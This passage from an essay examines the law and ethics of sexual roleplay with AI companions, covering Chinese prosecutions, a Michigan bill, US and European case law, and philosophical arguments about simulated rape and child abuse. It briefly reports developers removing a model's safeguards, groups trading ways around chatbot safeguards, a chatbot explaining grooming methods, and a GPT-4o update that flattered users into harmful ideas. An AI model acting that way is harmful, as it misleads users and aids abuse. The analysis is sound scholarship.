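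Zhou also argued that the authorities should have started with warnings or instructions to fix the app. Some other developers have responded to the arrests by expanding their lists of sensitive words and strengthening their filters. China's Interim Measures allow adults to have virtual partners, but providers now risk prison if they let those partners talk about sex.

### Later Chinese convictions

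A second group of developers went to prison in 2026 (Legal Daily, 2026). Zheng, a former programmer at a large game company, found a foreign sex chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build his own. He and five others removed a model's safeguards and launched the service on an overseas platform in January 2025. Paying users chose a character, generated a sexual chat and then spent points on pictures of the scene. The service produced more than 370,000 still images but took in only $24,000 before the police arrested the group in September.

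The court in Yuyao, a city in Zhejiang province, sentenced the six defendants to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed. They had argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had real control over the output.

Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that when sentencing, courts should distinguish public distribution from closed interaction, and mass generation from generation on request. She also wanted them to make some allowance for the huge number of images that AI can easily produce. Under her approach, privacy can reduce a sentence but not prevent a conviction.

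Seven people who sold AI-made obscene pictures of cartoon characters received lighter sentences in October 2026, according to 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026). They sold about 130,000 images in online fan groups for some 160,000 yuan, and the court gave them suspended terms of between eight months and two years. They had pleaded guilty and handed back the money, which explains at least part of the difference. The case began when a man paid ten yuan for what he thought was a custom comic, found obscene pictures and went to the police. He hadn't chosen to see them, so the offence principle gives some support to a rule against selling such pictures to unsuspecting buyers. It supports the AlienChat convictions much less, since most of the sampled customers had sexual chats and, according to user testimony, actively encouraged them.

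### Michigan's House Bill 4938

American legislators have also proposed prison for suppliers. On 11 September 2025, six Republicans in the Michigan House of Representatives introduced an "anticorruption of public morals act". Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4938* (2025) would make it a felony to knowingly distribute prohibited material over the internet to anyone in the state. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison and a $100,000 fine, rising to 25 years and $125,000 for more than 100 pieces of material.

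Prohibited material includes any depiction, description or simulation of many listed sexual acts, whether "real, animated, digitally generated, written, or auditory". These include moaning, "sensual voice content" and AI-generated sexual activity, as well as any other pornographic material. A separate clause covers depictions of people who present themselves as the other sex. The only exceptions are for scientific and medical material and peer-reviewed academic work, so a novel would not be exempt as literature.

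A companion app that offered sexual roleplay would fall within this list even if it checked every user's age, because the bill applies to adults as well as children. The user in case 1 would probably commit no crime, because the bill punishes distribution to an "individual" and a person who types an explicit message to a chatbot sends it to a machine. Internet providers would have to filter prohibited material and block tools that bypass the filters, such as VPNs. A company that knowingly helped people reach the material could face a civil fine of up to $500,000 for each violation.

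The bill's title appeals to morality, but its sponsors also give other reasons. Josh Schriver, the lead sponsor, told people "Don't make it, don't share it, don't view it" and said the measures would defend children and put families first (CBS News' *Michigan GOP bill aims to ban pornography online*). A legislator concerned only about children could have required age checks. Banning access for adults needs a further reason, and the title suggests that this reason is morality.

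The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026. It could take effect only if a companion bill also became law. Democrats control the state Senate and the governorship, so the bill never had much chance of passing.

The bill's drafters tried to protect it from constitutional challenge by prohibiting only material that "at common law was not protected by adoption of the First Amendment". If courts took this to mean what they now call obscenity, the bill would prohibit much less than it lists. If they took it to mean whatever American states could ban in 1791, the bill would conflict with modern free speech law.

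### Obscenity and the American home

The US Supreme Court allows states to ban obscene material but not to punish people for having it at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searched Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting and found three reels of film. They watched the films and arrested him for possessing obscene matter. The Court reversed his conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a state has no business telling a man alone in his house what he may read or watch. Georgia had argued that obscenity might lead to sexual violence, but Marshall saw little evidence for this and thought the state should punish the violence instead.

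Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, the Court held that the right to possess obscene material does not include a right to sell it, even to willing adults. Justice Hugo Black complained in a related case that *Stanley* might protect only a man who writes salacious books in his attic, prints them in his basement and reads them in his living room. Black was joking, but a person can now come close to this by running an AI model on a home computer. *Stanley* protects that person much better than it protects a Replika subscriber, because the subscriber's scenes come from a company.

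In *Miller v. California* (1973), a majority of five set out the test for obscenity that American courts still use. Material is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. It depicts or describes sexual conduct, which state law must specifically define, in a patently offensive way.
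3. As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Court held on the same day, in *Kaplan v. California*, that a book with no pictures can be obscene, so text-only roleplay is not automatically protected. But the test is awkward to apply to a chat because it is unclear how much of the chat counts as the work. A jury might find no serious value in a single explicit scene, but the sexual parts may be a small fraction of a two-year conversation that also covers the user's job, divorce and favourite films. The examiners in Shanghai judged chats segment by segment, and 71 percent of the segments in their sample were not obscene.

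Community standards are also hard to apply to conversations that nobody else in the community sees. The nearest precedent may be *United States v. Thomas* (1996). A couple in California ran a members-only electronic bulletin board with sexual images, and a jury in Memphis convicted them under the standards of Tennessee, where a postal inspector had joined and downloaded the pictures. The couple argued that their community was the people who used the service. The appeals court disagreed, partly because the couple knew where their members lived and could have refused applicants from stricter places. A companion company that takes subscriptions from every state could likewise be tried under the standards of a stricter state, although American prosecutors now rarely bring obscenity cases over written material about adults.

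In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, decided the same day, the Court came closest to accepting Devlin's view. Two Atlanta cinemas showed sex films behind a plain entrance, with a sign warning that customers had to be 21. The owners argued that only consenting adults saw the films. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the state could still stop the showings to protect the quality of life, "the tone of commerce in the great city centers" and possibly public safety. He admitted that there was no conclusive proof that obscenity causes antisocial behaviour, but said legislatures may act on assumptions they can't prove, as they often do in business regulation. He quoted Irving Kristol's claim that societies banned bearbaiting mainly because it brutalised the spectators.

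Burger's concern about the tone of city centres doesn't apply to companions, because an app on a phone has no effect on it. His argument that legislatures may act on unproved assumptions would give a legislature much more support for restricting companions, because the evidence about them is also inconclusive.

Justice William Brennan had written the Court's first major obscenity ruling in 1957, but he dissented in *Paris*. He had come to think that nobody could define obscenity clearly enough to give people fair warning of what was illegal. He would have let states restrict it only to protect children and unwilling adults, which is roughly the position Feinberg later defended.

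All of these cases assume that the material is speech. *Garcia* left open whether a companion's words are speech. If courts treat them as part of a product instead, a state might not need to prove obscenity. It would still need a legitimate reason for its law, and American judges disagree about whether morality is enough.

### Lawrence v. Texas

In 1998, Houston police entered John Lawrence's apartment after a false report of a man with a gun, and arrested him and Tyron Garner for having sex. The Supreme Court struck down the Texas law against homosexual conduct in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). Justice Anthony Kennedy cited the Wolfenden Report among his reasons for rejecting a 1986 decision that had upheld a similar law. He adopted Justice John Paul Stevens's view that a majority's traditional moral disapproval of a practice is not a sufficient reason to prohibit it.

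Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that this "effectively decrees the end of all morals legislation", and named laws against obscenity, prostitution and adult incest among those at risk. Kennedy had tried to limit the ruling by writing that the case did not involve minors, people who might be injured or coerced, public conduct or prostitution. Judges have since disagreed about whether he rejected morality as a reason for law in general, or only as a reason to punish private intimate conduct.

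A law that punished the user in case 1 would be vulnerable on either reading, because he is an adult at home and nobody else is involved. A law that punished only the provider would be harder to assess, because it concerns a business. The nearest American cases on that question are about sex toys.

### Two rulings on sex toys

Alabama passed a law in 1998 against selling devices designed or marketed mainly to stimulate the genitals. People could still own them, use them and give them away. Sherri Williams, who sold them, challenged the law for years, and in *Williams v. Morgan* (2007) a federal appeals court upheld it. The judges held that public morality was still a legitimate reason for a law after *Lawrence v. Texas*. In their view, *Lawrence* at most protects conduct that is both private and non-commercial, and selling the devices in a shop is public and commercial.

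A different appeals court struck down a similar Texas law a year later in *Reliable Consultants v. Earle*. Texas said the law was meant to discourage "prurient interests in autonomous sex" and sexual gratification unrelated to procreation, and to protect minors and unwilling adults. Judge Thomas Reavley answered that banning the sale of sexual devices restricted people's freedom to use them, just as the Supreme Court had treated limits on selling contraceptives as a burden on the right to use them. He concluded that Texas was trying to control what people do in their own homes because it morally disapproved, which *Lawrence* does not allow. He thought concern for children could not justify so broad a ban.

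The Supreme Court refused to hear *Williams* in October 2007, four months before the Texas ruling, and has not resolved the conflict since. The Alabama decision binds federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the Texas decision binds those in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A panel of judges in Alabama's circuit later followed *Williams* in a case about a local ban in Sandy Springs, Georgia. The full court agreed to reconsider the case but dismissed it after the city repealed its ban.

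If Alabama and Texas passed identical laws against selling adults sexual roleplay with a chatbot, and courts treated roleplay as a product, these precedents could lead courts to uphold the law in Alabama and strike it down in Texas. Neither precedent binds courts in Michigan, so they could follow either one.

Reavley's argument is stronger for most companion users than for people who buy sex toys. Someone who can't buy a vibrator locally can order one from another state and keep it for years, but a companion stops working as soon as its provider is blocked. Alabama's supporters can argue that a shop's involvement ends with the sale, while a companion company takes part in every scene and keeps a copy, which makes each scene look more commercial and less private. The legislature could also reply to Reavley that people may still write their own stories or run their own models. However, most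 users don't know how to run a model, and writing a story doesn't give them the responses they get from a companion.

The constitutional basis for Reavley's view may also be weaker than it was. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and said that rights the Constitution does not mention must be deeply rooted in the nation's history. The majority said its decision did not cast doubt on *Lawrence*, although Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to reconsider that case. If a court defined the right narrowly, as a right to buy sexual products, it would find little history to support it. Free speech may therefore protect AI companions better than sexual privacy does.

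### Morals under the European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to limit the rights to private life (Article 8) and freedom of expression (Article 10) for several listed aims, including the protection of morals. Any limit must be set by law and be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights therefore accepts morality as a legitimate aim, but asks whether there is a pressing need for the restriction and whether it goes too far. This is close to the weaker kind of legal moralism, on which immorality is a reason for restriction that privacy and liberty can outweigh.

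In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights gave governments a lot of freedom to restrict expression on moral grounds. Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for children that included frank advice about sex. English courts convicted him of an obscenity offence and ordered the destruction of the seized copies. The judges found no violation by 13 votes to one. They said that Europe had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what their country needed. They also said that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", so offence alone does not justify a restriction.

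In *Müller v. Switzerland* (1988), the Court accepted fines for an artist and exhibition organisers who had displayed sexually explicit paintings. The exhibition was open to all ages and carried no warning. Like Handyside's book, the paintings could reach children or unsuspecting members of the public.

The Court gives states much less freedom to enforce morals when adults act in private. Sex between men remained a crime in Northern Ireland after England and Wales changed their law in 1967. Jeffrey Dudgeon, whom the police had questioned for hours about his sex life, won his case in 1981 by 15 votes to four. The judges accepted that the law aimed to protect morals, but said that a state needed particularly serious reasons to interfere in such an intimate part of life. They held that the shock some people might feel at private homosexual acts could not justify criminal penalties when only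 consenting adults were involved. Feinberg gives a similar answer to people distressed merely by knowing what their neighbours do.

In *A.D.T. v. United Kingdom* (2000), the British government argued that a man's sex with several other men at home was less private because he had filmed it. The European Court of Human Rights saw no real likelihood that he would make the tapes public, and ruled in his favour. By the same reasoning, a saved conversation with an AI companion shouldn't lose its protection merely because someone could leak it.

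Physical injury can change the result. In *Laskey, Jaggard and Brown v. United Kingdom* (1997), the Court upheld the convictions of men who had injured one another in consensual sadomasochistic sex. The judges relied on the protection of health, so they did not need to decide whether protecting morality would also have justified the convictions. Nobody can suffer such an injury in a text scene with a fictional adult.

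Dudgeon, A.D.T. and the men in *Laskey* were defending their own sex lives, so their cases don't settle what a state may do to a supplier. The closest European case involving a supplier is that of Mr Scherer, who ran a sex shop for gay men in Zurich. Swiss courts fined him for showing an obscene film in a back room. In 1993, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, concluded that Switzerland had violated his freedom of expression, because the room admitted only adults who knew what they would see. Scherer died before the Court could rule, so the Commission's opinion has limited authority.

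Four years later, the Commission rejected a complaint from a British man who had gone to prison for selling obscene videos by post. It said the two cases differed because a seller can't control who watches a cassette after delivery. A chat falls between the cinema and the cassette. The user can copy it, but the provider sends it only to his account and can check his age first. A company that checked users' ages and kept sexual content off until they turned it on could argue that its service was closer to Scherer's back room.

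## Roleplay of rape or child abuse with no real victim

Most liberals would accept case 1 if there were age checks and sexual content were off by default. Fewer people would consider those precautions enough for case 4, an assault fantasy between fictional adults, and hardly anyone would for case 5, a character presented as a child. Yet the user is an adult, the chat is private and the character does not exist, so the harm principle seems to give no reason to prohibit either. Philosophers have discussed the problem mainly through sex robots and video games, and their arguments need some adjustment to apply to text conversations.

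### Danaher's case for criminalisation

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, asks whether the law should prohibit people from acting out these crimes on robots. He assumes that the robot cannot be wronged and that using it makes the user neither more nor less likely to attack a person. His argument is:

1. The criminal law may properly regulate some immoral conduct even if it has no harmful effects on others.
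2. Simulating rape or child abuse with a robot is immoral conduct of this kind.
3. So the criminal law may properly regulate it.

Danaher's conclusion is tentative. He sympathises with liberal limits on the criminal law and thinks other considerations could outweigh the case for a ban.

Danaher borrows two theories to support the first premise. Steven Wall holds that the law may protect people's wellbeing, that wellbeing depends on self-respect, and that self-respect depends on good character, so the law may also protect character. Antony Duff would criminalise only public wrongs, which call for a collective response and deserve public censure. Danaher does not fully defend either theory, and a liberal can reject both. Wall's link between character and self-respect is also doubtful, since many cruel people think well of themselves.

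The second premise relies on the philosopher Stephanie Patridge, who argues that some images, such as racist caricatures, have a social meaning that no reasonable person can deny. According to Danaher, someone who enjoys a simulated rape either wants the real thing or is insensitive to what the simulation means in a society that often excuses rape. He also cites an experiment in which people found it hard to smash a fake baby's head on a table, even though they knew it was fake. He infers that anyone who enjoys simulated abuse must lack this aversion or have suppressed it.

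Even if that is right, the argument shows only that the conduct reveals a bad character. Wall's theory requires the conduct to damage the user's character, and a man who already had these desires may be no worse after the roleplay. Danaher's two explanations also do not cover some users. An assault survivor might write about an assault to regain a sense of control, and some women have fantasies in which they are the victim. Danaher sets such fantasies aside because they do not seem to raise the question of criminalisation, but a chatbot filter that blocked rape themes would block them too.

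Danaher's argument is weaker for text than for robots. The philosopher Gert Gooskens holds that people who act through an image only act "as if" they were doing what it shows. Danaher replies that a robot's user is in direct physical contact with it and is not acting through a character. This reply is less effective for text companions, because their users have no physical contact with them and often do act through a character. Danaher could still appeal to the social meaning of the scene, which does not depend on physical contact.

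The case is much easier to judge if a man believes that the character is a real child, because he is then attempting a crime. English law punishes attempts that could not have succeeded, and liberals can support this because someone willing to abuse a child is dangerous.

Danaher thinks prison would probably be disproportionate and suggests fines, therapy or education instead. The law could protect privacy by targeting manufacturers rather than users. He suggests that people may care less about privacy now that surveillance is common, but existing surveillance is a poor reason to reduce privacy further.

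### Sparrow on representing rape

Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, objects to a female robot built to refuse sex so that its user can ignore the refusal. He argues that such a robot may increase rape and expresses disrespect for women, and that enjoying it shows a bad character. He is mainly concerned with the ethics of designing these robots and does not argue for a criminal law.

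In his causal argument, Sparrow compares the robot to an advertisement. Companies spend billions associating products with pleasure because it makes people want them, and the robot associates rape with pleasure. Sparrow finds this persuasive but concedes that many of his opponents will not, because the research on pornography and media violence is still in dispute.

The argument from disrespect depends on what the act represents. Sparrow argues that the wider community decides this, and that it would see the rape of a woman even if the user says he is only having sex with a machine. The argument applies better to a company that designs and sells such a character than to a private user. Making the character takes a team, money and time, so the company expresses an attitude more deliberately than the user does, and women can see what it sells. If no woman ever encounters a private user's disrespect,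 it is harder to count as a setback to women's interests.

Sparrow argues that someone who repeatedly took pleasure in representing rape would be sexist and cruel, even if no one else saw the representation and it had no further effect. Critics reply that fiction is a protected space in which people can explore thoughts they would never act on. Sparrow has some sympathy for this, but points out that we do condemn people for enjoying racist representations.

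He also admits that it is puzzling why mistreating a robot should make someone vicious when patting a robot dog does not make anyone kind. He suggests that virtue may require action, while vice can consist partly in how a person feels. If so, the objection is to the user's feelings, and a law based on that objection would come close to punishing people for what they feel.

### The gamer's dilemma

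Danaher and Sparrow both have to explain why simulated murder bothers people so much less than simulated rape or child abuse. Luck observes in *The gamer's dilemma* (2009) that murder in a computer game "scarcely raises an eyebrow", whereas most people would condemn a game in which players abused a virtual child. Nobody real suffers in either game, so unless the two acts differ in some other morally relevant way, either both are permissible or both are wrong.

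Luck examines five possible differences between virtual murder and virtual abuse. The simplest is that society accepts only virtual murder. Luck argues that social acceptance cannot settle a moral question, and *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2014), a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, agrees. Other philosophers have since looked for a difference in the effects or meaning of the two acts, or in the player's motives.

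A liberal could most easily justify treating virtual abuse differently from virtual murder if it had worse effects. In *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma*, Montefiore and Formosa (2022) cite a review linking violent games to small increases in aggression, but find no good evidence that virtual abuse has worse effects than virtual murder. They consider such a difference possible but unproved.

Christopher Bartel argues that virtual child abuse is itself child pornography, while virtual murder is not murder. The obvious reply is that child pornography is so terrible largely because making it involves abusing a child. Neil Levy argues instead that such images make inequality erotic and so set back women's equality. Patridge objects that this explanation overlooks children, who surely have something to do with people's horror. Montefiore and Formosa respond that popular culture does sexualise teenagers,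 so the images could reinforce attitudes that harm children too. They also note that Australia recorded 396 homicide victims and 27,505 sexual assault victims in 2020, and that troubling attitudes to assault are widespread. Simulated assault may therefore reinforce harmful attitudes in a way that simulated murder does not, though nobody has measured this.

For companions, the most promising solution to the gamer's dilemma is to look at the user's motive. Garry Young distinguishes idle fantasies, which people enjoy without wanting the real thing, from surrogate fantasies, which stand in for something they do want. *Splintering the gamer's dilemma* similarly argues that virtual killing and virtual sexual abuse create different expectations, which bias people's judgements. Players usually kill to win or to advance a story, while sexual roleplay is usually meant to arouse. People would also be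 disturbed by someone who spent every evening murdering a helpless character purely for pleasure. But a filter can't detect a user's motive, and a liberal has no reason to ban roleplay over a bad motive that leads to no harm.

Others reject the intuitions behind the dilemma. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* concludes that virtual murder is wrong too. Montefiore and Formosa think that context, such as how realistic the scene is and how much choice the player has, explains many of the judgements. They suggest that any remaining difference may be a matter of taste or convention. If they are right, a legislature that relied on the intuition alone would be treating a strong reaction as a moral reason, a mistake Ronald Dworkin warned against.

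### Four possible routes to harm

The harm principle could still support a ban if roleplay endangered real people. Supporters of a ban can argue that roleplay makes users more likely to offend, helps abusers groom victims, or makes policing harder. They can also point to possible harm from the data used to train the chatbot.

**Raised risk.** McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, argue that abusive roleplay can desensitise users and let them rehearse abuse, and stress that some of it happens within communities. They cite an investigation by the research firm Graphika that found more than 10,000 chatbots presenting sexualised minors across five platforms. Some creators shared their characters for status, and groups traded advice on getting around safeguards. Such groups could encourage their members in a way that a private chat cannot. This is evidence that the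 chatbots and a community around them exist, but *Invisible No More* does not measure whether anyone became more likely to offend. It screened more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls, half of them about Replika.

Most of the closest evidence concerns sexual images of real children. Michael Bourke and Andres Hernandez reported in 2009 that 85 percent of 155 men in an American prison treatment programme for offences involving such images admitted to abusing a child in person. In 2011, Michael Seto and colleagues combined follow-up studies and found that only about 2 percent of online offenders had been caught committing a new contact offence within one and a half to six years. The first figure counts admissions, which men in treatment may have felt pressure to make, while the second leaves out the many offences that go undetected. Neither figure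 shows that the images caused abuse, because men who want to abuse children are also more likely to seek out such images.

Abusers have groomed children by showing them pornography to make abuse seem normal, and they could use a roleplay in the same way. McGlynn and colleagues also found that a general chatbot would explain grooming methods to a user who claimed to be studying the subject. These risks are a good reason to block such advice and to punish adults who approach children, but a weaker reason to ban a roleplay that no child sees.

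**Training data.** Real victims are involved if a model learned from records of their abuse. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 verified abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. A victim can reasonably object to a company profiting from a system that learned from a record of her abuse. The objection doesn't apply to a text model unless the model learned from comparable material. For text models, McGlynn and colleagues worry instead that providers train on users' abusive chats and so make later chats more abusive. They infer this from company policies but do not demonstrate it.

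Realistic AI-made images and videos of child abuse make it harder for police to find real children who need rescuing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, up from two a year earlier. Text rarely causes this problem, because a chat log contains no image that investigators could mistake for a real child. A man who messaged a real child might claim he thought he was talking to a chatbot, but few juries would believe him if he had used an ordinary messaging app.

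### Could fantasy replace abuse?

Some people argue that a harmless outlet makes real abuse less likely. Milton Diamond and colleagues reported in 2011 that recorded child sexual abuse fell in the Czech Republic after 1989, when pornography became widely available and possessing child abuse images was still legal. Communist rule ended at the same time, so the fall could have many causes. The images also involved real victims, and no possible benefit to other children would justify making them.

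Child-like dolls are a closer comparison. Craig Harper and Rebecca Lievesley surveyed about 200 people attracted to children and reported in 2022 that doll owners were less sexually preoccupied than non-owners and less aroused by hypothetical abuse. But owners also expected to enjoy sex with children more than non-owners did. The survey relied on self-reports and could not show whether the dolls caused these differences.

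None of these studies tested a chatbot, and together they do not even establish the direction of the effect. A randomised trial of abusive roleplay would be very hard to justify. Researchers could more easily follow people already in treatment and compare those who use such roleplay with those who do not, though the two groups would probably differ in other ways.

### The law on images and text

American law distinguishes images of real children from fictional ones. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 banned images that only appeared to show a minor, and the Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that such material "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

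Kennedy also rejected several of the arguments from indirect harm. He reasoned that adults can also use sweets and video games to lure children, and that the state should punish those adults. The government may not ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime, or suppress lawful images to make unlawful ones easier to prosecute. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but left open a narrow ban if technology ever made it impossible to convict people for real images. That has become more likely since 2002.

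Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers computer-made images indistinguishable from those of a real minor, as well as obscene drawings, even if no real child exists. The legality of private possession is still in dispute. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed.

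England and Wales go further on images but have no equivalent offence for fictional text.

| Material | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic image of a fictional child | Banned by statute, but *Ashcroft* protects some non-obscene images | Illegal to make or possess |
| Drawing of a fictional child | Illegal if obscene, with possible protection at home | Illegal to possess if pornographic, grossly offensive and sexually explicit |
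| Realistic image of an adult's rape | Illegal to distribute if obscene | Illegal to possess if pornographic and grossly offensive or obscene |
| Fictional text on either subject | Illegal to distribute if obscene | No specific possession offence, but general obscenity and communications laws may apply |

American prosecutors sometimes use obscenity law against written depictions of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of a man whose website published such stories.

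McGlynn and colleagues think that a user in England who shares an abusive character with others may break the Obscene Publications Act 1959. The Act is harder to apply to a private chat because it requires a person whom the material could corrupt. They suggest that a court might treat the chatbot as that person because users' prompts can retrain it, but this is a very broad reading of "person". They find a 2003 offence of sending obscene or indecent messages over a public network more promising, since it applies whether or not anyone receives them. On that reading, however, the offence might also cover case 1, so it could not single out abuse.

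English law treats objects less consistently. BioEdge's *How is the law going to deal with child sex robots?* reports that in 2017 prosecutors used a customs act of 1876 against people who had imported child-like dolls. *Child sex dolls and robots*, by the legal scholar Bela Chatterjee, finds that no single statute clearly covers the dolls and proposes new offences, with an exception for fantasy creations that people make themselves and keep for private use. Canada's ban on child pornography extends to some written material, but in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) its Supreme Court made a similar exception for work that a person creates alone and keeps for personal use. A companion chat would probably not qualify, because a company's system writes part of it.

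Lawmakers have begun to deal with chatbots directly. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids anyone to intentionally develop or distribute an AI system that has sexual text conversations while imitating a child. The state attorney general enforces it with civil penalties. It applies to case 5 but not case 4, and it does not target users. In Britain, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces illegal content or content harmful to children. McGlynn and colleagues instead want to make it an offence to deploy a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. Like dangerous driving laws, this would let prosecutors act before anyone was injured, but they would still have to show that the chatbot was dangerous.

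### Must a liberal who supports a ban accept moralism?

If research convincingly showed that private roleplay with a child character had no effect on anyone's behaviour, Danaher would still see a case for prohibition, but a strict liberal would have to stop supporting a ban. Anyone who still supported one would be relying on legal moralism, at least in case 5. Evidence that roleplay *reduced* abuse would separate the two positions less clearly, because Danaher accepts that preventing real abuse would outweigh his argument.

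A liberal can defend a ban as a precaution while the evidence remains poor. Feinberg's rules for risk support this because child abuse is so grave and the ban takes away something of little value to most people, provided there is some reason to expect the ban to reduce abuse. A companion that responds with enthusiasm might strengthen a desire, and a community that rewards its members might make that desire seem normal. But roleplay might instead serve as an outlet, which would weaken the case for a ban. A liberal can reasonably guess that encouragement is more likely than relief, but should be ready to change position if the evidence goes against that guess.

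The guess is a stronger reason to regulate providers than to imprison users. Banning companies from offering sexual roleplay with child characters deprives them of a product and their customers of one kind of story. Prosecuting the customers would harm them far more and might deter some from seeking treatment. Liberals can justify restrictions without the guess when a character imitates a real child or a system was trained on abuse images, because those cases have a victim.

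Some liberals will find this too contingent and say the conduct is simply too vile to permit. They would then be what Feinberg calls cautious liberals, and would treat case 5 as one of the rare harmless evils grave enough to prohibit. This is a limited form of moralism, and it commits them to banning case 1 only if they also think that conduct is seriously wrong.

The precautionary argument is weaker in case 4. Fantasies of force are common. Danaher cites a small study in which more than 40 percent of men reported them. Having one is therefore weak evidence that someone will commit rape, and a ban would restrict many people who never would. Adults also act out such scenes with each other by agreement, and a companion can likewise play an adult who has agreed to the scene and can stop it. Doing this in case 5 would change the case, because a character who is an adult playing a part is no longer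 presented as a child.

A liberal can therefore support a ban in case 5 and oppose one in case 4. Rivers offers what she calls a politically liberal argument for prohibiting sexual violence against robots, based on the standing of women who report rape, but extending it to private text would require evidence that the chats affect how people treat those women. Moralists who rely on social meaning have a different difficulty. Many people still make excuses for rape, while very few defend child abuse. So Patridge's argument about insensitivity to a widespread prejudice applies more strongly to case 4 than to case 5, although most people would rank the two cases the other way round.

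## Companies' rules for adult users

Even where the law allows it, an adult can act out an assault fantasy or an ordinary love scene with a chatbot only if its developer permits it. Some of the largest developers permit neither. A company can make such a rule without a vote and change it overnight. Liberals who would oppose the same restriction as a law have to decide whether they also object to it as a company rule.

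### Does the harm principle bind a company?

One argument that Mill's harm principle doesn't apply to companies' rules is that Mill was objecting to compulsion. A bookshop that stocks no erotica forces nobody to do anything, and a developer that declines to generate it seems no different. Mill also thought people were free to act on a low opinion of someone's private conduct by avoiding that person. Engineers who don't want to spend their careers improving a chatbot's sex scenes can claim the same freedom. Dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, since there are hundreds of companion apps.

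The case that it partly does also starts from Mill, who worried about social pressure as well as law. If every large developer refuses sexual roleplay for fear of disapproval, an adult who wants it faces that kind of pressure. Adults also have less choice than the number of apps suggests, because a small company may rent its model from a large one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude. If 30 apps rented their models from three developers and all three banned sexual content, customers would not find it in any of the 30.

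Changing companion providers is also harder than changing bookshops, because a bookshop's customers keep the books they have bought. A user may be able to copy the chat history, but another company's model will respond to it differently.

The harm principle therefore applies to companies to varying degrees. A developer that has never offered roleplay takes nothing away from its customers, but withdrawing it from people who have had a companion for two years takes away a good deal. If the few developers that supply everyone else all refuse to offer it, the result is close to a ban. Even then, a liberal could favor a law that makes providers let users export their characters and leaves people free to run models on their own computers, rather than one that compels anyone to produce erotica.

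### One-sided power over a companion

Lange objects to the provider's position in the relationship, whatever rules it chooses. He argues that the norms of friendship and love, such as keeping commitments and making up after a quarrel, presuppose three conditions:

1. Each party's contributions come from that party and not from an outsider's specifications.
2. No outsider can decide at will how either party behaves.
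3. No outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues.

An AI companion fails all three. The provider sets its tone and limits, can rewrite them without its consent, and can swap the underlying model while the chat history stays in place. Lange considers whether a nanny is in the same position. Parents set her duties and can dismiss her, but they can't rewrite her temperament, so if they dislike it they have to hire somebody else.

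He compares the provider to Cyrano de Bergerac, who hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's love. Even if Roxane knew this, she could not hold Christian to words that weren't his, and she would not be speaking to Cyrano. A Replika user who complained to her companion about the 2023 update was similarly complaining to something that hadn't made the change.

Lange's argument can be set out as follows:

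1. Anyone who deliberately leads people to rely on them takes on obligations about that reliance.
2. Providers use memory, warmth and growing intimacy to make users expect the commitment of a personal relationship.
3. Providers also keep the power to rewrite the companion, so the relationship can't support these expectations.
4. So there is a weighty reason, which other reasons can outweigh, not to design companions in this way.

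Lange answers the objection that users know they are dealing with a company's product by arguing that the design produces the expectations whatever users believe, and that a line in the terms of service does not cancel them. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't escape his obligations by pointing to a disclaimer. The comparison is weaker for a user who has already been through one update and stayed. She may hope that her companion will last without believing that she is entitled to it, and if it doesn't, she may be badly let down without having been wronged.

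OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT show why a company's power to change its chatbot unilaterally is hard to judge. In 2025, it replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and some users said they had lost friends and lovers. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reports that a petition to keep the old model gathered almost 6,000 signatures and that OpenAI eventually restored it. But in April of that year, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o so flattering that it validated harmful ideas. The company reversed the update within days, and that decision, also unilateral, protected people.

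Lange wants providers to stop companions from making promises such as "I'll always be here for you" unless the company will honor them. He also recommends independent review of important updates, advance notice, an opt-out period for users, and a way for them to take their history with them. An opt-out period would have let users keep the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the rule would need an exception for urgent safety fixes.

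These duties mostly concern how a company changes a companion, and they leave the company free to decide what to offer initially. A developer that has always refused erotic chats has not encouraged anyone to expect them. It may still owe something to users who become attached in other ways, because Lange applies a weaker version of his argument to general assistants when the provider foresees and allows companion-like use. His argument does not apply to a companion that the user runs and controls at home.

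### Responsibility for harm

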